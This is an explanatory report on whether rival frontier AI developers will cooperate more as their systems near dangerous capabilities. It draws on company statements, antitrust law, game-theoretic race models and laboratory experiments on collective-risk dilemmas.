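# Will competing AI developers cooperate as the stakes rise?

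## What is the prediction, and what would count as evidence for it?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They compete for customers, researchers, investors and computing power. Their systems are approaching dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause mass harm, such as mounting large cyberattacks, helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control.

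Some senior people in the industry predict that this danger will lead rival developers to cooperate more, and to sacrifice more to do so, as their systems approach dangerous capabilities. We call this the convergence hypothesis. If it is right, fear of the technology will lead developers to do voluntarily some of what laws and treaties would otherwise have to require. But if governments wait for this cooperation and it doesn't come, it may be too late to impose rules.

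### From a promise to a prediction

An early version of the idea was a promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would therefore "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

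This is a remarkable offer for a company to make, but it is looser than it looks. The lawyer Nicholas Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that OpenAI never defined a value-aligned project or said how close to AGI counts as close. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. A company could follow the Charter exactly and still race to the end if it judged that no rival qualified for its help.

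In his 2023 TED talk, *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, predicted cooperation across the whole industry. He argued that as more people saw what AI could do, they would understand how much trepidation it called for and begin to act in an "unprecedentedly collaborative way out of their own self-interest". He expected competitors to share technical information to make their systems safe, and he saw the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, as a start. He cited the Charter clause as a sign of how seriously OpenAI took the matter.

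After leaving to start his own company, Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever returned to the forecast in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025. He said most people who work on AI still cannot imagine how powerful it will become, because today's systems make too many mistakes to feel powerful. Once that changes, he said, the companies will become "much more paranoid" about safety. He predicted more cases of "companies that are fierce competitors starting to collaborate on AI safety", and mentioned a first small step by OpenAI and Anthropic. Felstead describes that step as an exercise in which each company ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released publicly.

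Sutskever also foresaw a "convergence of strategies". When Patel asked why the companies should converge, Sutskever said he mainly meant their strategies for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people would want. He thought it would be good if some kind of agreement restrained the most powerful systems, but he offered that as a wish, so citing him as predicting that the companies will slow down together goes beyond what he said.

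OpenAI's position changed in 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new list of commitments from its chief executive, has no clause about assisting a rival, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for one. The Charter stayed on OpenAI's website, so its standing is unclear. Altman also wrote that OpenAI expects periods when it must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which implies some waiting but not helping another developer to win.

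The boldest recent statement comes from Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", and that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until developers had shared safety bars. It is hard to tell how much he meant the remark about slowdowns as a forecast and how much as a plea. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that within a week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for an industry-wide slowdown and the heads of three rivals had publicly agreed.

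The hypothesis therefore has a modest version and an ambitious one. In the modest version, which is close to Sutskever's, developers share safety work and come to agree on what a safe system would look like. In the ambitious version, they hold back, or even stop competing, when they could make a fortune.

### Why rivals might race harder instead

The opposite prediction starts from the same observation, that AI is becoming very powerful, because that power also gives developers more reason to want to build it first. A developer that is ten years from AGI can spend three extra months on safety tests and make up the time later. If it is six months from AGI and a rival is two months behind, the same delay may permanently lose it the lead. So the competitive risk of being cautious rises when caution matters most.

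*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so developers willing to drop safety may get there first. In most industries, the loser of one round competes again in the next, and firms that expect to meet again have reasons to treat one another decently. But if the winner of the AGI race could turn its lead into a decisive advantage over everyone else, there would be no next round. Fear of that outcome could push otherwise responsible developers to cut corners.

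Good intentions may do little to help developers cooperate, and could make cooperation harder. A developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals has a moral reason to beat them as well as a commercial one. The Charter is compatible with this reasoning, since OpenAI promised to help only a project that shared its values. Governments can reason the same way about other countries. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

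This is the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing in these terms and then disputes it, arguing that racing raises the risk of disaster for the racer too, that its rewards may be smaller than they seem, and that it makes the opponent more likely to race. Formal models can produce either outcome. In work summarised by *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the value of arriving first can weaken safety, while a high enough shared risk of disaster can rule racing out.

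Optimists have a more practical reply. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) notes that Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk, and all run companies that are building it. They are rich, able and well connected, and Grace asks what would stop them if they talked and decided that they wanted a mutual pause. The small size of the group helps, because four people can negotiate in a way that four hundred cannot. But even with a deal, each of them would have to believe that the other three were keeping to it, and that nobody outside it, in China or elsewhere, was about to overtake them. Grace thinks these obstacles are easier to overcome than people assume, but presents this more as a challenge than as a forecast.

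### Cheap and costly cooperation

Both sides of this argument expect developers to become frightened, but they disagree about what frightened developers will do. Expressions of alarm, however sincere, are therefore poor evidence for either side.

OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 shows why calls for restraint are hard to use as evidence. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that, over a single weekend, the company described how it was using AI to speed up its own research and published its chief scientist's call for slowdowns. The chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable ones, because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. This need not be hypocritical, since a developer caught in a prisoner's dilemma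 would sincerely want a rule that bound everyone and would keep racing until it got one. Axios found many AI leaders appealing to governments to impose restraint that month, but such appeals fit the convergence hypothesis and its opposite about equally well.

Better evidence would be conduct that a racing developer would avoid, so the kind of cooperation matters a great deal. Felstead lists several forms that cooperation between AI companies could take, from exchanging test results to pausing development together. These forms and the Charter's promise can be ranked roughly by how much a developer would give up.

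| Form of cooperation | What it involves | What it costs a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety information | Telling rivals about accidents, near-misses and methods that make models safer | Staff time and some embarrassment |
| Testing one another's models | Running safety tests on a rival's systems and letting the rival do the same | Access, and the risk that a rival finds a flaw |
| Common standards | Agreeing how to test models and what results are acceptable | Some freedom to decide when a model is ready |
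| Pooled research | Putting money, staff or computing power into joint safety work | Scarce resources, and sole control of the results |
| Agreed restraint | A restraint agreement: an understanding to develop or release something more slowly than each would alone | Revenue, and perhaps the lead if a rival cheats |
| Giving up the race to help a rival | Stopping one's own project and assisting another, as in the Charter | The prize |

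The table's order is approximate. A strict standard that blocks a release could cost more than a small joint research fund, and testing a rival's unreleased model requires far more trust than testing one that any customer can use. Still, the top and bottom of the table differ greatly, and evidence about the top is only weak evidence about the bottom.

Sharing safety findings is weak evidence for the convergence hypothesis, partly because a developer in an all-out race would still share some. An accident at one company can bring lawsuits, regulation and public anger down on all of them, so helping a rival avoid one is often in a developer's own interest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives the convergence hypothesis and the racing view even odds, and thinks developers would share safety findings with a probability of 95% under the first and 80% under the second. Seeing them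 share should then raise confidence in the hypothesis from 50% to only about 54%. If a working restraint agreement had a 40% chance of appearing under the convergence hypothesis and a 5% chance under the racing view, seeing one would raise confidence from 50% to about 89%. Not seeing one would lower it to about 39%, so the absence of an agreement also counts against the hypothesis, though less strongly than an agreement would support it.

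Pausing also carries a different kind of risk from sharing safety methods. A company that shares a method and gets nothing back has lost very little, but one that pauses while its rival carries on may lose its position in the market. Restraint therefore requires some way of checking what the rival is doing.

Shared safety work can speed up the race. Pachocki says progress on alignment has been closely tied to progress in AI generally. He gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, which was key to the first AI assistants. If safety methods make products better or let companies release them sooner, rivals may gladly share those methods without slowing down at all.

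The law also separates cooperation that requires little sacrifice from cooperation that requires a lot. Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition. In the United States the central provision is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". The FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, one of two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law) explains that the Supreme Court long ago read those words as covering only unreasonable restraints. Agreements between competitors arouse suspicion because rivals who decide together can use their joint power to raise prices or offer less. Courts treat the most blatant agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal "per se", whatever the firms' reasons. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's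 benefits to competition against its harms. Felstead notes that courts ordinarily condemn agreements to restrict output outright, and sees a considerable risk that they would view a contract to pause AI development the same way. A company that pauses without any understanding with a rival has made no agreement and is unlikely to break section 1.

### Five questions for the historical cases

Frontier AI developers have been rivals for only a few years, too short a time to show whether they will cooperate as the stakes rise. Firms in other industries have faced serious dangers, and some of them cooperated. Whether their experience applies to AI depends on the answers to five questions.

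- Did the danger come from outside, or from the firms' own product? A drug company fights a virus by making more of what it sells. An AI developer may have to fight the danger by selling less, or by selling it later.

- What did the firms pool? Safety data, laboratory time, money and factories are very different contributions, and a press release about "collaboration" can refer to any of them.

- Did the cooperation touch the product on which they compete? Rivals can share the cost of basic tools and go on fighting over customers. That is weak evidence that they would hold back the product itself.

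- Who paid or compelled them? If a government supplied the money or gave the order, the case says more about what governments can bring about than about what frightened rivals do unprompted.

- How did it end? Some alliances dissolve when the emergency passes, or when one member sees a chance to win alone. Others outlive their purpose, and the habit of working together becomes a way to keep prices up or newcomers out.

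## Do higher stakes favour cooperation in theory?

Historical cases are easier to judge with some idea of when purely self-interested rivals would cooperate. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a fairly clear answer once the stakes are separated into a prize and a danger. For AI developers, the prize is the profit and power that would go to the winner of the race, and the danger is a disaster that would hurt all of them regardless of who caused it. A bigger prize makes racing more attractive, while a bigger danger makes it less attractive. More capable AI probably increases both, so the convergence hypothesis depends on decision-makers believing that the danger is growing faster than the prize.

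### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and a disaster would cost each of them 100. If both hold back, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of the prize, so each expects 50. If only one races, there is a disaster with probability d, and then nobody gets the prize. If there is no disaster, the one that races wins 90% of the time. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the probability of disaster is D.

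If d = 5% and D = 10%, a lone racer avoids disaster 95% of the time and then wins 90% of the time, which is worth 85.5. Subtracting 5 for the expected loss from disaster leaves 80.5. The same arithmetic gives the other figures.

| Game | Disaster risk | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | d = 5%, D = 10% | 50 | 80.5 | 4.5 | 35 |
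| Stag hunt | d = 25%, D = 40% | 50 | 42.5 | −17.5 | −10 |
| Harmony | d = 25%, D = 60% | 50 | 42.5 | −17.5 | −40 |

At the lowest risk, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a higher payoff by racing, whether its rival holds back (80.5 against 50) or races (35 against 4.5). So both race and get 35 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had held back.

At the middle level of risk, the two developers are in a stag hunt, a game named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. A developer does best by holding back if its rival holds back (50 against 42.5), and by racing if its rival races (−10 against −17.5). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither developer gains by changing course alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a developer should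 hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do so.

If there is a 60% chance of disaster when both developers race, each does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Holding back gives a payoff of 50 rather than 42.5 if the rival also holds back, and −17.5 rather than −40 if the rival races. Theorists call this situation harmony, and the developers need no agreement to cooperate in it.

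The best theoretical argument for the convergence hypothesis is that greater danger can move two selfish rivals from racing to restraint without making either any kinder. Some developers already talk as if they were in a stag hunt. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that he would prefer this, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

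If the prize doubles to 200 and the cost of disaster stays at 100, the value of d above which a developer answers restraint with restraint rises from about 21% to about 29%. At d = 25%, the bigger prize therefore turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a lone racer expects 110 and mutual restraint pays 100. If the cost of disaster doubles too, the threshold returns to about 21%. Raising both stakes in proportion changes nothing in this example, because only the ratio of the prize to the cost of disaster matters.

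The numbers are invented, and the ordering of the outcomes matters far more than the figures, as *Against racing to AGI* cautions about its own payoff tables. But other people have found the same switch from one game to the other in different ways. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, assumes that a lone builder always wins and that a mutual pause is worth nothing to either side. The race then becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom passes 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 50% if it is only as bad as winning is good. One reader objected that people in power may weigh things differently, because someone who expects superintelligence to save them from ageing and death might value winning very highly.

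In several models of races between countries, usually the United States and China, cooperation can become stable when the stakes are high enough. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, found that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived harm from AGI exceeds the advantage of developing it first, though rivals may still choose to accelerate. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", in which mutual cooperation and mutual racing are both stable, as in the stag hunt.

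In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) added the possibility that one side is ahead. A developer that has a comfortable lead and fears catastrophe may pause, while its rival races on because it sees a small chance to overtake. Both are most tempted to race when they are level. They also found that rivals have more reason to race when they are more certain of what it takes to build superintelligence, because each can better judge whether a sprint would succeed. This is a problem for the convergence hypothesis, because that uncertainty should shrink as developers get closer to superintelligence.

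### What the developers have to believe

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, sets out the conditions for cooperation more generally. A company should cooperate if doing so has the higher expected value, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. Five things therefore favour cooperation: trust that the other side will cooperate, large gains when both do, small losses from cooperating when the other side doesn't, small gains from exploiting a cooperative rival, and large shared losses when neither cooperates.

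Danger does not improve all five. In the worked example, moving from the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt cuts the payoff for exploiting a cautious rival from 80.5 to 42.5 and makes a mutual race much worse. Both changes favour restraint. But the payoff for holding back alone also falls, from 4.5 to −17.5, because a developer's own caution doesn't protect it from a disaster its rival causes.

The developers also need to agree on how dangerous the technology is. Askell and colleagues warn that cooperation is harder when some companies see less risk than others. In the example, suppose one developer believes the risks are 25% and 40%, while its rival believes they are 5% and 10%. The confident developer races whatever its rival does. The worried developer knows this, and its best response is to race too (−10 against −17.5). Both therefore race, although the worried developer would gladly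 have stopped. Evidence that convinced only the more cautious companies might change very little.

However, Askell and colleagues think simple games of this kind make cooperation look harder than it is. Companies can invest in safety by degrees, and trust can grow as each sees the other keep its word. They also point out that drug companies care about speed too, but generally don't race to the bottom on safety. They think this is because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs costly for the firm that sells them. AI companies face weaker versions of these pressures.

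### Why a shared disaster may deter nobody

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In this model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, the winner takes nearly everything, and a failure ruins both. The loss from ruin counts equally against deploying and against waiting for the rival to deploy, so its size doesn't affect the decision.

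A small change to the worked example shows how this happens. Suppose the rival is certain to race and a second racer adds no danger, so the risk of disaster is 25% whether or not the developer races. Racing then yields 12.5 and holding back yields −17.5. If the disaster were ten times as bad, racing would yield −212.5 and holding back −242.5. Racing is better by 30 in both cases.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite a negative expected value. This region widens as the potential disaster grows, because more deployments have a negative expected value while the incentive to deploy stays the same. Tan also argues that "warning shots", accidents short of catastrophe, will not slow the race, because they do not reduce the winner's prize. If that is right, there is much less reason to share Sutskever's expectation that visibly powerful AI will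 make companies more cautious towards one another.

The disagreement stems from different assumptions about what a developer can change by holding back. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, with the race already under way, while Abraham and colleagues model the choice before the race starts. AI developers are racing now, which favours Tan's starting point, but they can also talk to one another and slow down in response to what they see. If a developer's restraint would make its rival stop, the full harm of the disaster counts in favour of restraint. If the rival will race regardless, a developer can remove only the danger it would add itself. In the harmony case above, that added danger was large enough to make restraint worthwhile even if the rival kept racing. It may be close to zero where one reckless developer is enough to cause the catastrophe.

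### Skimping on safety to get ahead

Developers rarely choose between full speed and stopping, so *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that decide how much safety to give up. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time. Enmity measures how much each team minds a rival's success. At zero enmity, a team is indifferent to who wins, and at maximum enmity, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

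More enmity makes teams take more risks, and more teams usually do too. The surprising result concerns information. Take two teams at maximum enmity, with differences in capability that can be twice as large as anything a team could gain by abandoning safety. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster:

- 0% if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
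- 42% if every team knows everyone's

A team that doesn't know where any team stands in the race, including itself, must choose one level of safety for all circumstances, and in this case full safety is the best choice. Once teams know each other's positions, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little if the runner-up is close behind.

Full public information can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. Otherwise, the model suggests that letting rival developers see how close they are could make a tight race worse. However, each team in the model chooses only once, so nobody can reward a cautious rival or punish a reckless one.

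### When rivals meet again

Developers release new models every few months and can react to what the others did last time. This can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, both developers hold back until one of them races, after which both race for good.

Let R be the reward for mutual restraint, T the temptation payoff from racing alone, and P the punishment payoff when both race. A developer that keeps its side of the bargain gets R every round. One that cheats gets T once and P ever after. Keeping the bargain pays if

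δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

where δ, the discount factor, is the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with this one. It falls if developers are impatient, and also if there may be no next round.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, T is 80.5, R is 50 and P is 35, so δ has to be at least 67%. Doubling both disaster risks lowers the requirement to 41%, while doubling the prize raises it to 77%, so the two kinds of stakes have opposite effects, as they do in a single round. These figures assume that the industry continues after each disaster.

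Cooperation is harder to sustain when one round could settle the race for good. If a developer values the next round at 95% of this one but sees a 30% chance that this round will be decisive, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7, or 66.5%, just below the level needed for cooperation. If everyone knows which round is the last, there is no threat of later punishment in that round, and in a prisoner's dilemma cooperation then unravels from the last round to the first. Askell and colleagues argue that very rapid progress could turn responsible development into something closer to a one-off game. They also note that the race may have no finish line, and that companies may just keep trying to stay ahead of one another.

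Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) examines firms that keep prices high through an unspoken understanding, backed by the threat of a price war. When demand is high, a firm that undercuts the others can gain unusually large sales at once, but it is punished later, perhaps when demand is back to normal. So the temptation to cheat is often greatest in a boom.

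The worked example shows the same effect. If the prize doubles for this round only, the discount factor required for cooperation rises from 67% to 81%. A developer that thinks it is close to AGI is in something like a very large boom, and may doubt that ordinary times will follow.

In Rotemberg and Saloner's theory, a cartel can survive a boom by lowering its prices, which gives up some profit but makes cheating less rewarding. They found the behaviour of American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s consistent with this. A later test, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found little sign of price wars during booms in concentrated industries, though prices in high-margin industries did move against the business cycle more than prices elsewhere, as the theory predicts. By analogy, AI developers strongly tempted to cheat might keep to a modest slowdown when they could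 no longer sustain a strict one. The analogy is limited because booms don't also bring a cartel closer to a shared disaster.

### Models with both a prize and a danger

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is the closest theoretical treatment of the convergence hypothesis, because it combines repeated choices with shared danger. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed. Safety research advances at a steady pace, g, which is slower than a firm at top speed. When the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

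Whether firms race or pace themselves (develop only as fast as safety allows) depends on how the rate of disaster during a race compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. Above 1, pacing is still stable but an all-out race is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Faster safety research also favours pacing.

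So greater danger can lead profit-seeking firms to hold back without any government involvement. But two features of the model are reasons to be less optimistic. The first is that if capability is already far enough ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean losing too much growth and spending too long under threat. If rivals put off cooperating until the danger is unmistakable, it may therefore be too late.

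The other is secrecy. If firms hide their newest models for a time before release, one can cheat and build up a lead before its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if that delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that information makes matters worse, but Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn. Seeing that a rival is close behind encourages a developer to cut corners, but seeing that the rival has kept its promise gives the developer a reason to do the same. In practice, one inspection might reveal both how close a rival is and whether it has kept its promise.

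In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which stopping is permanent. They find that when firms trust each other only moderately, quicker detection can backfire by tempting each to wait for the other to stop first. When trust is very low, both race until disaster strikes.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* attempts to measure how strongly the prize for winning drives labs to race. The economist Li Gan models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs cross this period in 18 months. If all three had to move at the speed that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

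These figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The more useful finding is about why labs go too fast. Each wants to win, and each ignores the part of the danger that falls on the others. Removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that share is still 69%. The share would be smaller if the other cause were removed first, but the result suggests that sharing the winnings could remove much of the extra risk that fear alone would leave in place.

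Open publication has a similar effect in Gan's model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan acknowledges that real publication is delayed and that foreign rivals would read the findings too.

The number of developers also matters. Gan finds that adding labs makes each one race harder. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts them from safety towards speed. Beyond a certain market size, the firms in their model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In Gan's model, a single lab that adopts the cautious pace gets only part of the benefit, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. For a small group of developers already in a stag hunt, cooperation still depends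 on whether each trusts the others enough to go first, and theory cannot determine how much trust real people show.

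## Do people cooperate in experiments when disaster looms?

Economists and psychologists have tested part of the convergence hypothesis in the laboratory, usually with climate change in mind. In a typical experiment, a group of strangers must pay enough money into a common fund to prevent a disaster that would cost them most of what they have left. People cooperate more when the danger is greater, but many groups still fail to raise enough, and most groups fail when nobody knows exactly how much is needed.

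### Paying to avoid a shared loss

The standard version of the game comes from *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (Milinski et al., 2008). Each of six players received €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into the fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had not paid in. If it fell short, they risked losing that money. No groups reached the target when the risk was 10%, and one in ten did when it was 50%. Even at 90%, only about half succeeded, as *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* also notes.

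Groups succeeded more often as the risk rose, as the convergence hypothesis would predict, but expected earnings explain much of the pattern. If a group shares the cost equally, each player pays €20 and keeps €20. If nobody pays anything, each player can expect to keep €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. The groups facing a 10% risk were therefore right to gamble. The result at 90% is more worrying, because cooperation was worth five times as much as gambling and half the groups still missed the target.

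In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) tested whether talking would help. They had 240 students in Magdeburg play the game with a 50% risk, and a computer made everyone's payments in the first three rounds. In half of the groups, it charged all six players the same amount. In the rest, it took €12 from each of three players and nothing from the other three, which created rich and poor players. In some groups, players could also announce twice during the game how much they intended to pay, but the announcements weren't binding.

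| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Rich and poor players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Players largely kept their pledges. In the last three rounds, groups of equal players pledged an average of €29.60 and paid €30. In the unequal groups, success depended heavily on whether the rich players contributed early. In the first round in which they had a choice, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. Each condition had only ten groups, so the differences in success rates could partly be luck. Even the increase from two successes to six is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

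*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication improved results. It helped cooperative players persevere when their group had fallen behind, but had no effect on determined free riders.

A leading AI developer resembles a rich player in that it has more room for restraint than its rivals, and they will notice whether it goes first. But a developer that slows down might lose its lead, whereas a rich player who paid more did not become poorer than the others as a result.

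### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Players in these games knew that €120 would keep them safe. In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't know the threshold. Hurlstone, White and Newell describe the experiment's design in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025). Groups of ten bought chips for a common fund. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1, and every chip in the fund paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought too few, each player lost €15. Some groups knew they needed exactly 150 chips, while others knew only a range in which every number was equally likely to be the threshold.

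When players know the threshold is 150 and each is due to buy 15 chips, nobody gains by cheating on the others. Leaving out one expensive chip saves a player about €1, but the group then misses the threshold and the player loses €15.

If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The €0.05 payment brings the buyer's return to €0.20, but the chip costs €1. The group as a whole would gain €2 from the purchase while the buyer would be worse off, so uncertainty about the threshold turns the game from a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

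The same calculation for each range matches the results closely:

| Where the threshold lies | What one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if the group would otherwise be one short | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | about €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | about €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | about €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | about €0.20 | 0% |

An expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range of possible thresholds for disaster is narrower than about 16. Cooperation collapsed once the range was wider than that, which suggests that players needed to know how close they were to disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg had found in 2012 that uncertainty about how much damage a disaster would do had no such effect.

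Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) found that all groups succeeded when they knew the threshold. Groups generally did worse when the threshold was uncertain, especially when players didn't know the odds of it lying in one place or another. They coped better if some members showed early on that they were willing to pay a fair share.

Barrett and Dannenberg's players made only one set of payments, so they had no chance to learn that the threshold was near and adjust what they paid. Hurlstone and colleagues gave their players that chance. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia to play in groups of six over ten rounds, with each player losing 90% of their remaining money if the group's payments fell short of the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest started out knowing only that it was between $0 and $240, and halfway through the game,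 some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

If the threshold is set at its average value of $120 for every group, 90% of the groups that knew it from the start would have avoided disaster, compared with 30% of those that started out uncertain and never learned more. A vague warning that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 raised the share only to 40%. A precise warning that it lay between $108 and $132 raised the share to 70%, though with so few groups even this increase could be due to chance. After the precise warning, groups could have guaranteed their safety if each player had paid $22, but only two groups in ten paid that much.

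However, people were much less selfish than theory predicted. Groups that received no warning paid in about $101 on average, while a model of self-interested players predicted about $11. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite evidence that people contribute more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none. Fear of a disaster at some unknown point can therefore lead people to cooperate a good deal, but still not enough to prevent it.

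### How well does anyone know the threshold for AI?

AI developers don't have a known threshold like €120. The point at which a system becomes catastrophically dangerous may depend on its capabilities, the safeguards around it and who can use it, and it may be very different for cyberattacks than for escape from human control. Developers also don't know how likely each possible threshold is, so their situation is closest to the one in which Dannenberg and colleagues found the worst results.

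This weakens one of the more hopeful results from theory. The firms that pace themselves in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly where the safe limit is, so they can stop there. Real developers would have to agree on the limit, and a developer that wanted to continue could always argue that it was further away.

The experiments also bear on Sutskever's expectation that companies will change their behaviour once AI feels powerful. A frightening incident might convince every developer that the danger is real, but they probably still wouldn't know whether they could safely train one more generation of models or five more. In that respect the incident would resemble the vague early warning, which did little good. Tests that measured how close a system was to a dangerous capability would be more like the precise warning.

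Developers who don't know where the real threshold lies could agree on a limit and treat it as the threshold. Groups in laboratory experiments did something similar when they proposed a collective target before each player pledged a contribution. Hurlstone and colleagues report that in earlier experiments where the real threshold was uncertain, players pledged less than their proposals required and then contributed less than they had pledged. Developers would still be tempted to exceed an agreed limit if they all suspected that going slightly over it would be harmless.

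One reason to be more optimistic about AI is that one frontier developer out of four or five might change the chance of disaster a lot by slowing down, whereas one chip out of 150 hardly changes it. Each developer comes closer to deciding the outcome when there are fewer of them and each adds more to the danger, even if the threshold is uncertain.

### Larger prizes

In all of these games, players could only lose. The British television show *Golden Balls* provides evidence about how people behave when they can win a prize. At the end of each episode, two contestants secretly chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. This is nearly a prisoner's dilemma, since stealing never pays less than splitting and sometimes pays more.

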